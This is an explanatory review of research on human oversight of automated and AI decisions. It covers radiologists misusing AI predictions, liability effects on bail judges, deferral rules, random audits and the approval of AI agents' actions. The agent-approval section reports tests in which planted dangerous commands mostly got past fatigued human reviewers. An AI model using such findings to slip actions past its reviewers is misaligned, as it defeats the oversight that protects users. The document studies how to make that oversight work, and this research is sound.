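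Another purpose of human review is to give people a hearing. Green accepts that some decisions require judgement about a person's circumstances, and that automated decisions can deny people notice and a real chance to challenge them. Someone wrongly refused a benefit may know that the agency has confused them with a relative, knowledge that no experiment in the meta-analysis would capture. An appeal to someone who can change the decision may serve this purpose better than having an official check every recommendation, because the person affected can supply the missing facts.

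The reply most relevant to safety, which Vaccaro and colleagues make themselves, is that it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare, catastrophic errors, even when the system is more accurate on average. For example, the intensive-care doctors in the simulated ward described earlier stopped 83% of extreme doses and 29% of safe ones. If letting an extreme dose through is as bad as stopping a safe one, their review helps only when more than about a quarter of the recommendations are unsafe. If it is 100 times as bad, review helps even when only one recommendation in 280 is unsafe.

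This argument depends on reviewers catching the rare errors, and ordinary trials are usually too small to show whether they do. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. A hospital can find out much sooner by planting dangerous recommendations in a simulation and counting how many its own staff stop, as long as the planted errors are as rare and as hard to spot as real ones.

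## Why do reviewers make decisions worse, and what helps?

Reviewers may lower a system's accuracy because they have no useful information that the system lacks, or because they have such information but combine it badly with the system's output. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

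### What radiologists gained from AI and from clinical history

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. They estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. For some patients they saw only the X-ray. For others they also saw an AI's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray.

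Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of every answer by its agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had the X-ray and the patient's history. The main results concern two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The AI had an area under the curve of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's unaided reading with the AI's prediction reached 0.88, so the radiologists' readings contained useful information that the AI's prediction lacked.

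With the X-ray alone, radiologists' probabilities differed from the specialists' verdict (0 or 1) by 0.226 on average. Clinical history reduced this gap by 0.009, or 4%. The AI's predictions increased it by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so any average benefit was very small at best. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own predictions about 18% closer to the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. Lack of effort wasn't an obvious cause either, since offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference.

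The gain from clinical history is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. It shrank to 0.002 after the researchers corrected the radiologists' probabilities for over- and underconfidence, and to 0.004 when they kept only the cases on which the specialists clearly agreed. Either figure could be due to chance. The AI's lead also depends on whose opinion it is measured against. The AI beat only 43% of the radiologists when the standard was the average opinion of the other participants. Showing radiologists the AI's predictions didn't help by this standard either.

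On average, the gains and losses from the AI's predictions cancelled out. The predictions helped when they put the probability of an abnormality close to zero, but did harm when they fell in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, while harming the performance of those who had already been confident that nothing was wrong. Having more evidence would not, on average, make someone who used it correctly do worse, so the radiologists must have been making some mistake in combining the AI's predictions with their own assessments.

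### Too much weight, too little weight, and counting twice

Agarwal and colleagues describe the possible mistakes in terms of odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. In simplified notation, their model is

$$\log O_{\text{final}} = d\,\log O_{\text{own}} + b\,\log F_{\text{AI}}$$

where $O_{\text{own}}$ is the odds after the radiologist's own reading and $F_{\text{AI}}$ is the factor for the AI's prediction. Correct reasoning means that $b$ and $d$ both equal 1 and that $F_{\text{AI}}$ includes only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. Automation bias means giving the AI too much weight relative to one's own reading ($b > d$), and automation neglect means giving it too little ($b < d$). The remaining mistake is to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it comes from the same X-ray. The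 paper calls this signal dependence neglect, but it amounts to counting shared evidence twice.

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and an X-ray shows a shadow that is four times as common in patients who have it. The shadow raises the odds of pneumonia from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of 31%. The AI detects the same shadow and also predicts 31%, so its prediction adds no information. A radiologist who treats its prediction as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again, to 16/9, or 64%.

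This can easily change the decision. The researchers estimated from the radiologists' choices that a typical radiologist considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed abnormality. That implies ordering follow-up when the probability of an abnormality exceeds one third. The correct probability of 31% is just below this threshold and 64% is far above it, so the patient gets an unnecessary follow-up even though neither the radiologist nor the AI misread the X-ray.

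Underweighting the AI can't cause this kind of harm by itself, as long as the radiologist gives their own reading its proper weight. Suppose the radiologist starts at 20% and the correct answer, given the AI's prediction, is 60%. If they underweight the prediction, they move towards 60% but stop short. If they stop at 30%, their decision stays the same and they only miss a benefit. If they stop at 45%, they cross the one-third line, but the correct answer is also above it. Any change in their decision is therefore an improvement, given the available evidence. Overweighting is riskier because it can overshoot. If the correct answer is 30%, a radiologist who goes from 20% to 45% crosses the line by mistake.

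Double counting can move the radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 60% and the AI, using the same image, puts it at 30%. The AI's lower estimate would normally be a reason for doubt. But a radiologist who treats that estimate as independent evidence goes up to 85%, because 30% is well above the 10% base rate.

The radiologists' answers fit this description. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their probabilities on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. In the best-fitting model, they double counted and also gave the AI little weight, with $b$ at 0.26 and $d$ at 0.88. The low weight reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In the pneumonia example, a weight of 0.26 lowers the final answer from 64% to 39%, which is still above the threshold for follow-up.

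The researchers also sorted the readings by how double counting would affect each one, and compared the AI's actual effect with the effect it would have had on someone who reasoned correctly. Negative numbers mean smaller errors.

| Effect of double counting on the estimate | Share of readings | Actual effect of AI | Effect with correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves it the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
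| Moves it the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The large gain in a quarter of the readings almost exactly offsets the smaller losses in the rest.

This part of the analysis relies on the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without AI, and the researchers didn't preregister their method of comparing models. The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's prediction was close to zero, which doesn't fit a rival explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists fear liability and so raise their estimates but never lower them.

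The effect of AI also varied between radiologists, with about 48% improving on average. Martin (2026) reanalysed the same 227 people in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* and found that, among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that participants who were more confident in their own first judgement gave the AI's advice less weight, even though the AI was often more accurate. This may explain Martin's result, since overconfident people would discount the most useful advice.

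### Either the radiologist or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out whether the AI, a radiologist or both should read each X-ray for cloudy areas in the lungs, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. If a missed abnormality costs less than $100, the AI should handle almost every case alone. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases (51%), but they should see the AI's prediction in only a small share of cases. That share would be much larger if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

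The result may not apply to other tools. CheXpert dates from 2019 and gives only probabilities, and the researchers doubt that the conclusion necessarily holds for generative AI. Radiologists found more cancers with AI in the Swedish breast-screening trial, but that trial tested more than showing them a prediction.

### Liability and the pull of a recommendation

A reviewer can also reason perfectly well about the evidence and still decide badly, because overruling a recommendation carries a personal cost. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, modelled this for a decision between a safe option, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as release. Let $c_I$ be the cost of jailing someone harmless and $c_{II}$ the cost of releasing someone who offends. The best rule is to release when the probability of an offence is at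 most

$$p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}$$

If the algorithm recommends jail, a judge who releases the defendant and turns out to be wrong suffers an extra penalty $\Delta$, perhaps an audit or bad publicity. The judge's threshold then falls to

$$\frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta}$$

With both costs equal to 1, the judge should release anyone whose risk is 50% or less. If $\Delta$ is also 1, the threshold falls to 33%. A judge who puts the risk at 40% after considering everything, including the recommendation, will therefore jail someone they believe the court should release. In such cases the judge's private information no longer affects the outcome, which defeats the purpose of having a judge review the recommendation.

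The paper contains no data, but *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found a similar effect among bail judges in Kentucky. The judges could already see a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The predictions stayed the same, but judges decided against money bail for these defendants about 50% more often.

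The new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, so part of the rise could have come from judges who had ignored them before. Albright estimated that judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. A low-risk prediction could hardly have given judges any new information about these people.

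Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. The figures are consistent with this, but they don't measure blame, and some judges may instead have accepted the state's view of what to do with moderate risks. The figures also don't show that the decisions got worse. Earlier research on sentencing guidelines, which Albright cites, comes closer to showing harm, because it found that officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence and that these errors affected the sentences judges imposed.

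McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should less often give the recommendation that reviewers are reluctant to overrule, and should give none when it is unsure. The radiology results are a separate reason to try the second idea, because the AI's uncertain predictions were the ones that did harm.

### Mechanical approval and misplaced changes

Critics of human review often worry that reviewers will approve whatever the system recommends. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students. Participants predicted American pupils' percentile ranks in a maths test from short profiles, and received recommendations from either an algorithm or another person. Some had to accept the recommendation. Others could change it, but the form was already filled in with the recommended number, so they could submit it as it was.

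The reviewers changed 63% of the recommendations, so mechanical approval was not the main problem. But their changes made the predictions slightly worse. Their average error was 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for people who couldn't make changes. They changed 60% of the recommendations that were badly wrong (by at least 26 points) and 64% of the others, and made smaller changes to the badly wrong ones. They were also more confident in their predictions than the people who couldn't make changes.

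These reviewers had the same facts as the algorithm and never learned the right answers, so they had little chance of recognising a bad recommendation. The experiment is therefore a good reason to be wary of review by people without private information, but it is much weaker evidence about doctors, who can learn things from examining a patient that the algorithm doesn't know.

People do sometimes follow wrong advice. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), incorrect support from a supposed AI system affected participants' judgements of defendants. This is consistent with the finding that radiologists underweight AI, because someone who gives a usually reliable system the right weight will still do worse when it is wrong. To show automation bias, a study has to show that people gave the advice more weight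 than its overall accuracy justified.

### Time pressure and loss of skill

The radiologists in the experiment made these errors even though they had no time limits. They took an average of 2.8 minutes per patient, and slightly longer when they saw the AI's predictions. Giving reviewers more time may help with other mistakes, but it is unlikely to stop them from counting the same evidence twice.

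*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The researchers were studying how people experience such work and didn't measure how many marking errors got through, so the workshops can't show how much the time limit reduced accuracy.

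Loss of skill happens more slowly. A doctor who mostly approves an AI's diagnoses gets less practice at making them, and may gradually lose the independent judgement that makes review worthwhile. Researchers often name this risk, but a trial that lasts an afternoon can't detect it. The radiology experiment provides only limited evidence. In one part, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients' X-rays in each of four sessions, at least two weeks apart, with AI for half of them. Their unaided readings were, if anything, slightly more accurate in the later sessions. But the patients were the same each time, and 120 readings with AI over a couple of months are a poor guide to the effect of using it every day for years. To find out, a hospital would have to measure its doctors' unaided accuracy from time to time, as in the trial design by Wang and Baiocchi.

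### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the system's, so that it can't influence how they look at the case. This seemed to help laypeople correct a faulty model in the apartment-pricing experiments described earlier, but the results for professionals are less encouraging.

*From Tool to Teammate*, the trial of a collaborative system described earlier, randomly assigned physicians to see the AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored three points higher than those who decided first, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher). On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the test that matter most for patients, they scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

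One reason may be that the AI's opinion wasn't really independent when it came second. The physicians had to type in their own three diagnoses first, and in 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's list then included all three. When the AI went first, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in only 3% of cases. A physician who goes first may therefore see the AI repeat their diagnoses and mistake this for confirmation. Designers could prevent this by having the system produce its list before it receives the physician's.

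Deciding first didn't help the radiologists either. In one part of their experiment, 35 of them assessed 50 patients without AI and then assessed the same patients again with it. The AI's average effect was no better than in the other parts. This is what we would expect from double counting, because a radiologist who has already written down 31% must still realise that the AI's 31% comes from the same shadow to avoid counting that evidence twice.

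### Feedback on outcomes

Reviewers might learn when to trust a system if they found out afterwards whether they or the system had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only 10 told participants the correct answers. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. The table shows how the combination of person and AI compared with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

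| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those in which people also saw explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The estimated difference between having and not having feedback was 0.34 overall (−0.01 to 0.69) and 0.60 where people also saw explanations (0 to 0.94). Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations are useful mainly when people can check them against what happened. This is plausible, and the difference would be large enough to turn an average loss into a gain. But none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the experiments that gave feedback may have differed in other ways too. Only 24 measured effects came from experiments with both feedback and explanations. The participants included both professionals and laypeople, so the result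 isn't specific to experts.

Feedback is also hardest to give where it would be most useful. A bail judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done, and a radiologist may wait months for an outcome or never learn it. Hospitals could have reviewers practise on old cases with reliable answers. It would make sense to include cases in which the reviewer and the system relied on the same evidence, since ordinary experience doesn't seem to stop reviewers from counting that evidence twice. The Vietnamese radiologists, who had no such practice, used the AI no better in their fourth session than in their first.

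### Training, warnings and responsibility

Doctors who have had general training about AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those who received answers with serious planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free answers.

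Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. The comparison group also received good advice rather than none, so part of the gap may come from that advice helping them. The radiologists had some training too, including a video, 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions, and a test of whether they had understood the instructions, but they still didn't combine the evidence correctly.

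Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. About half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic-light rating and a score for each recommendation's reliability. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (1.4 to 13.9).

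The traffic light was based on ratings from three other language models, so it gave physicians new information as well as a reason to be careful. It would be less useful for mistakes that all the models make. Half of all cases also contained errors, far more than a hospital would tolerate. With fewer errors, the light would almost always be green, and physicians might soon stop paying attention to it.

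*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested whether it matters who is responsible for a mistake. In the simulation, 96 licensed physicians in four groups of 24 diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then change their answers.

| What physicians were told about responsibility | Final accuracy | Difference from the first group |
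|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% | |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| A reminder of responsibility whenever physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) |

Making physicians fully responsible had no visible benefit, which is a problem for laws that rely on liability to keep reviewers alert. Sharing responsibility may have made them less careful, although the difference could be chance. The reminder probably worked because it appeared when a second look was most useful. All four groups gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so the reminder improved on deciding first alone.

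Both the traffic light and the reminder worked for practising physicians, but on only six and ten written cases each. Liu and Wu warn that doctors may tire of such reminders, as they do of other alerts. Faas and colleagues propose redesigning the reviewer's job more broadly, with clearer duties, more insight into the AI's weaknesses, work that uses the reviewer's expertise, and contact with other reviewers. This might keep reviewers attentive for longer than a coloured light would, but Faas and colleagues did not test in their workshops whether it helps reviewers catch more errors. A hospital could compare the two approaches by planting errors for reviewers to catch, both when it introduces the approaches and six months later.

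## How should limited human review be spent?

Warnings and reminders lose their effect if reviewers see too many. An organisation can also protect reviewers' attention by giving them fewer cases, but it then has to choose which cases to send them and find a way to monitor the rest.

### When to defer

Deferral is a rule that sends some cases to a person and leaves the rest to the system. Unlike a list of permitted actions, it gives the person full freedom, but only in the cases it sends them. A case with recorded facts $x$ should go to a person if

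$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid x, \text{person}] - C(x) > \mathbb{E}[r \mid x, \text{system}]$$

where $r$ is the reward and $C(x)$ is the cost of the review in the same units.

A common shortcut is to defer the cases the system is least sure of. This considers only the right-hand side of the inequality. Suppose a hospital has 100 scans of each of two types and enough staff to read 100 of them:

| Type of scan | System right | Person right | Change if people read them |
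|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Clear, with an unusual implant | 85 | 97 | +12 |

The system's confidence is lowest on the blurred scans, but people find them hard too. Deferring them to human reviewers lowers the number of right answers from 145 to 140, while deferring the scans with implants raises it to 157. If each review counts as 0.05 of a wrong answer, deferring the implant scans still gives a net gain equivalent to seven right answers.

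The shortcut works when people are better than the system on the cases that are hard for it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. For each sentence, an AI checker repeated the same task 50 times: it searched the web and rated the sentence as accurate or inaccurate. Its confidence was the share of valid ratings that agreed. People hired online rated the same sentences without the checker's help.

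| Sentences | AI checker right | Majority of human raters right |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| The 280 with confidence of 62% or less | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| The other 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |

Letting people decide the 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct answers. This took roughly 1,500 human ratings, since each sentence had 5 or 6 raters. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which probably exaggerates the gain a little.

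Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters saw the search results and quotations the checker had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Raters who saw its explanation, verdict and confidence relied on the checker too much.

Human reviewers can also check only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tested this on reviews of research papers, in which language models rated ten aspects of each paper. Adding human opinions on two well-chosen aspects achieved 86% to 94% of the improvement from adding them on all ten. These opinions came from existing reviews, so the study didn't test how people would answer if asked about only two aspects.

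### Reviews that cannot change the decision

A reviewer who knows something the system doesn't is still of no use if nothing they could say would change the decision. Suppose a model puts a patient's probability of pneumonia at 30%. A radiologist's reading would raise it to 45% in four in ten such cases and lower it to 20% in the rest. If the hospital treats only patients above 50%, the reading never affects treatment.

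If a missed pneumonia is twice as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the hospital should treat anyone whose probability of pneumonia is above one third, so the patients at 45% now get treated. If an unnecessary treatment counts as a loss of 1, treating these patients lowers the expected loss for each from 0.9 to 0.55. The reading is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 per patient, and the hospital should ask for it only if it costs less than that.

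Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, call this quantity boundary regret, the expected loss from keeping the system's decision after hearing the reviewer's opinion. They calculated it from five radiologists' real readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. For each radiologist, they treated the majority opinion of the other four as the truth.

They then looked at each of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition separately. When misses and false alarms were equally bad, readings that improved the model's prediction more also tended to be more valuable for the decision (average correlation 0.48). When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, review had no estimated value for 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, review had no estimated value in 97.4%.

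Ranking cases by expected boundary regret made better use of scarce reviews than ranking them by the model's uncertainty, as long as many cases lay near the treatment threshold. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues similarly that reviewers of language-model answers should consider how likely an error is, how much it matters and whether they can fix it. In its test, however, when reviewers could check 20% of the answers, ranking by all three factors left users exposed to almost the same number of wrong answers as ranking by risk alone.

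### Learning a deferral rule from past decisions

An organisation rarely knows in advance how well people and a new system would each do on every kind of case. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, estimate both from records of human decisions. Their method trains a policy $\pi$, which chooses actions, and a router $d$, which gives the probability of sending each case to a person. It maximises

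$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[d(x_i)\,\big(r_i - C(x_i)\big) + \big(1-d(x_i)\big)\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i\right]$$

where $\pi_b$ is the past decision-makers' estimated policy. The first term uses the recorded rewards as they are, because people made those decisions. The second is the importance sampling estimate for the new policy.

Training the policy and the router together can work better than training the policy first and then the router, because the policy doesn't have to be good at everything. For example, a simple model that can't fit every case may do very well on half of them if the router sends the other half to people.

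The method assumes that there is no unobserved confounding and that each action was sometimes chosen in similar cases (support). Where support is missing in tasks with two actions and two outcomes, Gao and colleagues suggest assuming that the action nobody chose would have turned out worse. This may be reasonable for posts that moderators always delete, but in medicine it would make any bad practice that all doctors follow look correct.

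They tested the method on text from biomedical papers that five people had labelled. They set the rewards themselves, giving 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the total reward on about 300 test items, minus a penalty for human review.

| Cost per review | People alone | Policy alone | Policy, then router | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 231.5 | 250.3 |
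| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 231.3 | 237.5 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 231.0 | 239.7 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 230.3 |

Deferral helped most at a review cost of 0.1, where it beat the better of the model and people alone by 8.5 points, or about 4%. At 0.05 it beat people by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. When the review cost was zero or very high, deferral could only match the better of the two. Joint training also generally did best on a second set of real labels and on two datasets with simulated people.

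### Deferral when the records leave something out

Unobserved confounding can make a deferral rule take decisions away from the people who should make them. In the earlier example with grey-looking patients, 72% of those who got fluid recovered, compared with 65% of all 200 patients. A rule based on these records would give everyone fluid without consulting the staff. Only 60% would then recover, because the staff had given fluid mostly to patients who didn't look grey.

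Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, use the marginal sensitivity model to guard against this. The recorded results already show how well the staff did, so their value needs no adjustment. The system gets the worst value consistent with the assumed limit on confounding, $\Gamma$. Half the patients in the example got fluid, so the worst-case recovery rate for giving it to everyone is

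$$\frac{72}{72+28\,\Gamma}$$

With $\Gamma = 1.2$ the rate is 68%, and the system would still take over. Once $\Gamma$ exceeds about 1.4, the rate falls below 65% and the patients go to the staff. In this example the true $\Gamma$ is 4, so the cautious rule is right.

The full method repeatedly finds the worst-case weights and adjusts the policy and router to do better under them. Gao and Yin prove that, with enough data, it improves on a baseline policy if its worst-case estimate shows an improvement and $\Gamma$ is large enough to cover the real confounding. They also show that people may still be needed however much data is collected. If people use unrecorded facts to do better than any policy based on the record could, the router should keep sending them cases, provided the benefit exceeds the cost of their time.

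The evidence for the method comes mostly from simulated decisions. In tests based on loan applications and a stroke trial, the researchers simulated the loan officers and doctors. The robust method did best when they set $\Gamma$ correctly, and setting it too high reduced the gain. A method that ignored confounding did not reliably improve on the baseline. Another test used real labels from the five annotators, but the researchers created the confounding by deleting selected records. None of these experiments shows how well the method would use what real doctors notice at the bedside.

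In both methods, the person decides without the system's advice. This fits the radiology finding that either the AI or the radiologist should usually decide alone.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents run commands, edit files and send messages, and many ask the user to approve each risky step. This can use up a reviewer's attention on requests that are nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check stopped 89%.

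Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason, although people who click without reading also get through more requests, which could explain some of the drop. The company was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the check would have blocked.

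The automated check let 116 of the test's dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only 6 of these. This suggests that equally inattentive people reviewing everything the check allowed would catch about 5% of the dangerous commands it missed. People who saw only a few requests a day might do better, but the test didn't measure this.

The information in a request also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from raw invoices. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the file came from.

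| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Fuller information clearly helped, but reviewers took at least twice as long as with a short description, so the same staff could review only about half as many requests this way.

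Better displays don't always lead to better judgements. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a redesigned summary of an agent's work. They found errors faster, but their final verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes the automatic tests didn't reveal. The participants failed to fix 43 of 71 of these mistakes, and in 34 of those 43 cases rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation therefore can't rely on reviewers to ask for a second opinion when they need one.

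### Random audits

The cases that people review under a deferral rule are a poor guide to how well the system performs overall. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the checker was right on 60.5% of the deferred sentences but 87.7% of all sentences. To measure overall quality, people need to check a random sample.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small sample of this kind with a cheap automated measure of many more cases. For an average, the estimate is

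$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

where $f$ is the automated measure, the first sum covers the $N$ cases without human labels, and $Y_i$ is the human label for each of the $n$ audited cases. The second term corrects the measure's average error.

Suppose an automated grader passes 90% of 10,000 outputs. People check another 200 chosen at random. The grader passes 16 that they fail, and fails 4 that they pass. The correction is (4 − 16)/200, or −6 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 84%. Its standard error is

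$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10-0.06^2}{200}+\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. The 0.10 is the share of audited outputs on which people and the grader disagree. If the grader passed 180 of the 200, people passed 168, so the human labels alone also give 84%, but with a standard error of 2.6 points. Getting it down to 2.2 with human labels alone would take about 270 of them.

The method doesn't assume the grader is accurate, but a bad grader can make the estimate less precise. If people and the grader disagreed on 40 of the 200 outputs instead of 20, the standard error would be 3.1 points, higher than if the grader were ignored. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the grader's scores by a weight $\lambda$ in both terms. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the human labels. In the first example, the best weight is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error to 2.1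 points. With the worse grader, the best weight is about 0.15, and the standard error is just under 2.6 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same idea to choose the automated measure that saves the most human labels.

The formula closely resembles the doubly robust estimator, but the cases people check in an audit are chosen at random, so unobserved confounding can't affect the selection.

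### Rare errors and changing reviewers

A random audit is poor at finding rare but severe errors. If one output in 1,000 contains such an error, an audit of 200 outputs has an 82% chance of finding none. Reviewers would need to check about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Deferral misses the errors that the system makes with confidence. By Jain and colleagues' figures, the AI checker was wrong on about 111 of the 280 deferred sentences and about 125 of the 1,638 it kept, so more than half of its errors were in sentences that no person would have checked.

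If people know where a severe error could occur, they can check those cases more often. For example, an organisation might review one in 5 commands that delete data and one in 100 of the others. Each reviewed deletion should then count as 5 commands in the overall estimate, and each other reviewed command as 100. Targeting reviews this way doesn't help with kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

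Deferral also changes the reviewers' work, because they now see only the cases the deferral rule sends them. A rule learned from old records assumes that they will do as well as they did when they saw every kind of case. Jain and colleagues found that performance can change quickly. As raters gained practice, quotations and search results stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that revealed more of the checker's judgement made them less accurate.

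A reviewer's alertness may also depend on what they have just seen. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task. They fixed only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly between the visible failure and the hidden mistake. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is very uncertain. A steady supply of hard cases might keep reviewers alert or exhaust them.

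An organisation can check whether its reviewers are getting better or worse by sending them a small random share of all cases, whatever the deferral rule recommends, and comparing their results over time. These extra cases would also keep reviewers in practice on ordinary work and provide new data for the deferral rule.

### When the human answer is wrong

Both deferral and audits usually treat human labels as the truth. Suppose that in the audit of 200 outputs, people were wrong about 8 of the 16 outputs that the grader passed and they failed. The true pass rate would then be 88%, but the corrected estimate would still be 84%. A larger audit with the same rate of human error would only make the organisation more confident in the wrong figure. Counterfactual annotations have the same weakness when nobody can check them against real outcomes.

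This problem grows as systems improve. If a system is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no questions and a reviewer on 5%, and their errors are independent, the reviewer is wrong in 72% of their disagreements.

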